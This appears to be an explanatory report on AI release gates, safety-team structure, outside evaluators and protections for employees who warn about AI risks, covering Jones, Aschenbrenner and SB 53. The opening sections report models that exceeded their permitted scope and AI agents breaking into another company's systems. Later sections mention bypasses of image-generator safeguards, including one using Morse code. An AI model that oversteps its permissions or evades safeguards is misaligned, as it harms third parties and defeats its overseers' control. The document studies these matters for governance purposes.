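OpenAI's decision to give up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that an internal test can stop a release. Before selling the model to anyone, the company found in tests that it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it had permission to do. An agent with that fault might be told to examine one server and go on to attack another. OpenAI gave up the launch when it was only weeks away, a decision its own employees had found hard to imagine in 2024.

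The earlier pauses are weaker evidence because they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Axios quotes OpenAI's technical report as conceding that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." A release gate is supposed to make people act on such signals before outsiders are harmed.

### Why OpenAI could stop

In 2024, a safety researcher who wanted to delay GPT-4o would have had to argue that a rare failure might one day do great harm. By late September 2026, everyone at OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company, and another incident had just occurred in training, so a report that a new model exceeded its permissions needed very little explanation. Canton saw the same change at Facebook after users found the hole in the nudity filter.

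OpenAI also had another model to sell when it shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Astra had been on the market for less than a month, and customers could keep using it. The fallback plan for GPT-4o would have worked the same way. It is much harder to stop the release of a model that a company needs to catch up with a rival.

By late August, Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, so they, like OpenAI, had a reason to slow down, though that may not last. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, said OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone. He thought a pause could hold only if the whole industry joined it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed a letter asking governments and companies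 to control the pace of AI development together.

The written threshold probably also helped, because critics could quote it and OpenAI's staff had a standard that the company had already accepted. But the definition of Critical was just as clear in July, when OpenAI would not say whether its models met it. A threshold seems to work best when people outside the company know enough about the model to argue that it has been crossed.

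Money could have influenced the decision in either direction. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to release new products quickly. But another public attack by its agents just before the sale might have cost it more than delaying a model.

OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the formal procedure contributed. The executives may have agreed to a stop that the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or Altman may have decided first and asked the group afterwards. A competitor that wanted to copy the result would need to know which of these happened.

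### Safety moves into research

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff during the same months. In July 2026 Heidecke left, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which draws on a report in Wired, describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has merged safety into research.

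The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for each subject reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW, which had repeated the claim, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

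Both sides say that different people are responsible for different dangers, and they disagree mainly about what to call this arrangement. OpenAI had also told a journalist in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. Dylan Scandinaro, whom the company hired from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead preparedness, now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Saying that a team still exists tells outsiders little if its work, staff and leader have all moved.

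OpenAI's original procedure, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, assigned the Preparedness team to combine research, test results and forecasts from across the company into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. Somebody still has to do this, because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether a model had both strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for a long time. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist might each see only their own part of that problem. Jain could combine their findings if both specialists report to her, but she would have to do so alongside the rest of her job.

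### Beside the builders or apart from them

Chen defended the merger by arguing that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A tester who works with researchers learns about a new ability months before launch, when the team can still change how it trains the model. A separate team may learn of it only when the model arrives for its final check, and the people working to meet the launch deadline may not read its warnings. Many security departments have put their specialists into product teams for this reason.

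Critics of the merger reply that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay a product. The team's manager reports to someone who wants the model to succeed and decides on promotions. A tester there may learn to keep quiet without being ordered to, by noticing which findings get her invited to the next meeting. A separate team at least gives the board, regulators and journalists someone to ask when a dangerous model is released.

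OpenAI's record does not clearly favour either independent or embedded safety teams. In 2024 the company had a named Preparedness team, which still had to fit its tests of GPT-4o into a week. In 2026, after moving safety into research, OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1. This record is a reason to doubt that independence on an organisation chart is enough to stop a launch. The 2026 decisions are not good evidence for embedding, though, because the attack on Hugging Face had made people in every department more cautious.

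A company can use different arrangements for testing and for release recommendations. Testers could work beside the researchers during development, while the person who recommends for or against release reports to someone without a launch target, such as the board's safety committee. The person making the recommendation should receive the testers' results directly, so that a research manager could dispute a finding but not keep it from the people who might act on it. This would cause some delay and resentment, but far less than sending every test to a distant department.

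### Evaluators from outside

Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind policy researcher, told the Washington Post in 2024 that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own safety policies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers host evaluators from independent organisations. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

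An evaluator working inside the company could learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how long the tests had taken, whether the company had a fallback plan, and whether senior managers had overruled their advisers. During the trial in India, she might have asked why a model was answering users before the safety board had seen it.

So far the pledges have produced more promises than published results. Then, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor who checks the controls once a year would see much less than an evaluator who is present when a launch date slips or a test fails.

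Amodei's proposal would let outsiders observe the decision to release a model, but not block it. In the week of the GPT-4o tests, an embedded evaluator would have heard the same complaints as everyone else in the office, and the launch could still have gone ahead. She would have made a difference only if she could take an objection to the board before the launch, or tell the public afterwards that the company had rejected it. Even a company that is unwilling to let her stop a release could agree to both.

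## What happened to employees who pressed a warning

An employee can take a warning to the board or the public, but may have to defy a manager to do it. Shane Jones at Microsoft and Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI both went over their managers' heads. Neither was on a red team, so their cases show how a company handles a warning it did not ask for.

### Jones and the image generator

Jones was a senior software engineer. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that he did not help develop Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, and tested it in his spare time. The product used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model.

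On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL·E 3's safeguards. They told him to file a report in Microsoft's system for security incidents. He later gave GeekWire the text of the reply, which he said came the same day. The security staff wrote that they monitored the company's network and user accounts, and that the problem he reported did not seem to affect either. They referred him to OpenAI's website and closed the case.

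The security staff may have been right by their own rules, since Jones was reporting a safety failure and nobody had broken into anything. Jones says the alternative, the Office of Responsible AI, was little better. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) wrote that the office took reports through an email address that reached five people, and that it gave no tracking number. He added that a senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him the office did not forward reports about the product to its team. Jones is the only source for these details. Microsoft has said in general terms that its reporting channels are "robust".

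Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and, he says, heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3 until it was safe. Microsoft had an observer on that board. According to Jones, his manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once and would explain why by email. He deleted it but says he never received the explanation.

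In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft's image generator, among other tools. On 30 January Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state, saying this was the kind of abuse he had warned about.

Microsoft and OpenAI replied that they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not get past their safety systems. Jones had written on 14 December that it still worked. No independent test has settled the question. Both sides could be partly right if Jones got past one safeguard and the companies counted only failures of the whole system, or if the companies judged that his pictures broke no rule.

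Jones's later complaint was easier to check because it did not depend on a trick. In an internal post on 14 February, he wrote that the prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He says the post received more than 70,000 views. OpenAI had reported in October 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts.

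On 6 March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He also sent the board more than 200 example images. He told the FTC that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product, add warnings or change its Android rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to say more (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended that he use its internal channels.

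By 8 March, Copilot Designer was blocking several prompts linked to Jones's examples, including "pro choice", and refusing to draw children with assault rifles, according to a CNBC report that The Decoder relayed. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Jones had pressed the company internally for three months, and these changes came within two days of his letters becoming news. Publicity probably hastened them, although Microsoft said it adjusted its filters continually.

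Jones kept his job, according to *Shane Jones*, an undated case study by AIWI, a group that advises AI workers with concerns. The product stayed on the market. OpenAI met Jones to discuss his findings. He found people there who wanted his reports, and the company later thanked him publicly for another finding, that users could get forbidden pictures by writing their requests in Morse code.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

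In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology's design from employees' discussions. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Two anonymous sources told the Times that executives informed the staff in April 2023. The executives did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was acting alone.

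Aschenbrenner worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies who might steal its models or methods. By his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, colleagues and some leaders mostly found the memo helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says this made the company's leaders unhappy and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

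OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the company had accused him and another researcher of leaking, on the word of one unnamed person. The two sides agree on little else:

| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| State of security | Far too weak to stop foreign spies | Disagrees with his description |
| Formal warning | Received one for going to the board | Its reply to the Times, as printed, does not mention one |
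| The alleged leak | A brainstorming document he sent to three outside researchers, with the sensitive parts removed | Told him it contained sensitive information, by his account |
| Reason for dismissal | Told that the memo was a major reason | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" |

He says OpenAI's example of sensitive information was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timetable the company had already made public. Without seeing the document, outsiders can't judge whether that line was the only problem with it.

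The order of events is also uncertain. The Times treated the early 2023 hack as the incident Aschenbrenner mentioned on the podcast. But an OpenAI spokeswoman, quoted by CryptoSlate, said the company had dealt with that hack and told the board about it before he joined. If so, either the incident a few weeks after his memo was a different one, or he misremembered the sequence.

The two explanations for Aschenbrenner's dismissal could both be true. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was being dismissed instead of warned. The company might normally have given only a warning for sharing the document, but dismissed him because he already had one over the memo. In that case, he lost his job for leaking, but would have kept it if he had never written to the board. A personnel file might show whether that happened, but neither side has published one.

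There may have been other reasons. Aschenbrenner says a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and he was among the few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Sam Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023. Aschenbrenner also had something to gain from the attention. Patel told listeners in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm and had published a series of essays about AI that day.

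OpenAI later set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. No public evidence connects the committee to Aschenbrenner or his memo, and OpenAI's head of security said the company had been investing in security for years before ChatGPT.

### Why employees keep quiet

A confidentiality agreement usually covers far more than a company's technical secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret is knowledge that would help a competitor copy the system. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions. An employee who revealed that a team had only a week for its tests could therefore be breaking a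 contract, even though this would not help a competitor build a model.

A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids criticism even when the facts are public. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Shares can make up much of an AI employee's pay. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and was removing the clause. But employees who had to decide before his statement could not have known that the company would never carry out the threat.

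Some findings are also dangerous to publish. If Jones had explained his technique on LinkedIn, anyone could have tried it. Without the explanation, readers had to choose between his word and the companies'. The "car accident" prompt avoided this problem because a journalist could type it and see the result. Aschenbrenner could not have done the same with his memo, since a convincing public account of how to steal a model would help a thief.

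This makes the most serious warnings some of the hardest for outsiders to assess, which is a good reason to let employees take the details to a regulator or another body that can test their claims in private.

### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for stronger protection for employees who warn about AI risks. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that AI companies knew much more about the risks of their systems than they had to tell governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the employees were not yet illegal.

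The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that a person has already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
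4. It will not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The letter's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

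The letter can be criticized for giving few specifics. It did not identify a dangerous product, a skipped test or a manager who had ignored a warning, and it mentioned a history of retaliation in the industry without describing any cases. Readers who doubted that there was a problem would have found little in it to change their minds.

The letter is better evidence that some employees felt unable to speak than of what they would have said. The signatories could fairly answer that they were asking for permission to disclose details their contracts covered, but they could have cited incidents that were already public.

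The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it does not settle who decides when the other channels have failed. An employee might think the channels had failed when the company had listened and disagreed. If managers expected employees to go to the press whenever they lost an argument, they might tell fewer people about problems, which would make those problems harder to find. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, though in 2024 they did not think one did.

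### What the law protects now

California has since turned part of this into law. SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or punish the employee for doing so.

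The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but journalists are not on the list.

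A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salaried red teamer who tests whether a model can help make a virus should qualify, but a product engineer who happens to find the same danger probably would not. Legislators also dropped contractors from the protections, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill, so most external red teamers are not covered. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered far more people.

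People SB 53 does not cover may still be able to use California's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a superior. An engineer who sees a developer break SB 53 could have protection for reporting it, even if handling risk is not part of the engineer's job. The general law is less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, which was the gap the open letter described.

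SB 53 would not have helped Jones. He was not responsible for assessing the product's risks, and a sexualised picture of a car accident is far from the catastrophes the statute covers. Aschenbrenner would have had a better case, because he worked on severe risks and took his memo to the board. He would still have had to show that weak security created a catastrophic risk, and the Act would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers. Under California law, the employee has to show only that the protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The case could therefore have depended on whether Aschenbrenner was dismissed, rather than given a warning, because of the memo.

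The Act also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, according to the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the person who made a report must receive monthly updates, and officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. Jones complained in 2024 that Microsoft had no way to follow a report through to a result. A developer following SB 53 could not close a covered report on the day it arrived and say nothing more.

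No comparable federal protection existed when the Act took effect. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but in January 2026 *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit*, from the California legal publisher CEB, described federal proposals as "stalled". Federal law does protect employees who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That could cover an employee who reports that an AI company lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who reports a dangerous model that the company has described to investors truthfully.

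### The warnings that stay private

The public hears mostly about warnings that failed, because an employee who persuades a manager to fix a problem has little reason to call a journalist afterwards. The employee wants to keep the manager's goodwill, and the confidentiality agreement still applies.

The number of public complaints doesn't show how often a company ignores warnings, because it also depends on how many disappointed employees speak out. Suppose employees at each of two companies raise 100 serious concerns in a year. Managers at the first act on 80, and a quarter of the 20 disappointed employees go public, so newspapers carry five stories about ignored warnings. Managers at the second act on only 20, but its agreements restrict employees' speech so tightly that just one in 16 of the 80 disappointed employees goes public. Newspapers again carry five stories, although the second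 company ignored four times as many warnings. A company with no public complaints may have managers who handle concerns very well, or employees who are too frightened to speak out.

A rejected warning may also have been wrong. Managers sometimes reject a concern because the test was faulty or the danger was small, and the person who raised it may never accept their reasons. Nathan Labenz, the outside tester of GPT-4, had a better opinion of OpenAI after he saw work it had not shown him before. An employee who leaves in anger may never see such work.

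Company accounts have the opposite bias, so reading both kinds gives a fuller picture. But even together they can't show how often warnings succeed, because neither is likely to record concerns that people drop early, such as those of a tester who stops pressing after a hint from a manager.

A single case can still show that something is possible. If the reply Jones quoted is genuine, Microsoft's security staff could close a report about harmful images because it fell outside their job, and a company can fix that weakness without knowing how common it is. Evidence is also stronger when it does not depend on one person's memory, as with a message written at the time. The anonymous complaints about OpenAI's shortened testing became more credible when the company confirmed part of the schedule.

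Outsiders would need a record that includes the warnings that succeeded to learn how often companies act on them. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires could provide part of that record, but they go to officers and directors. A company could publish how many concerns it received each year, how many led to a change and how long the changes took, without revealing who raised them or how any attack worked.
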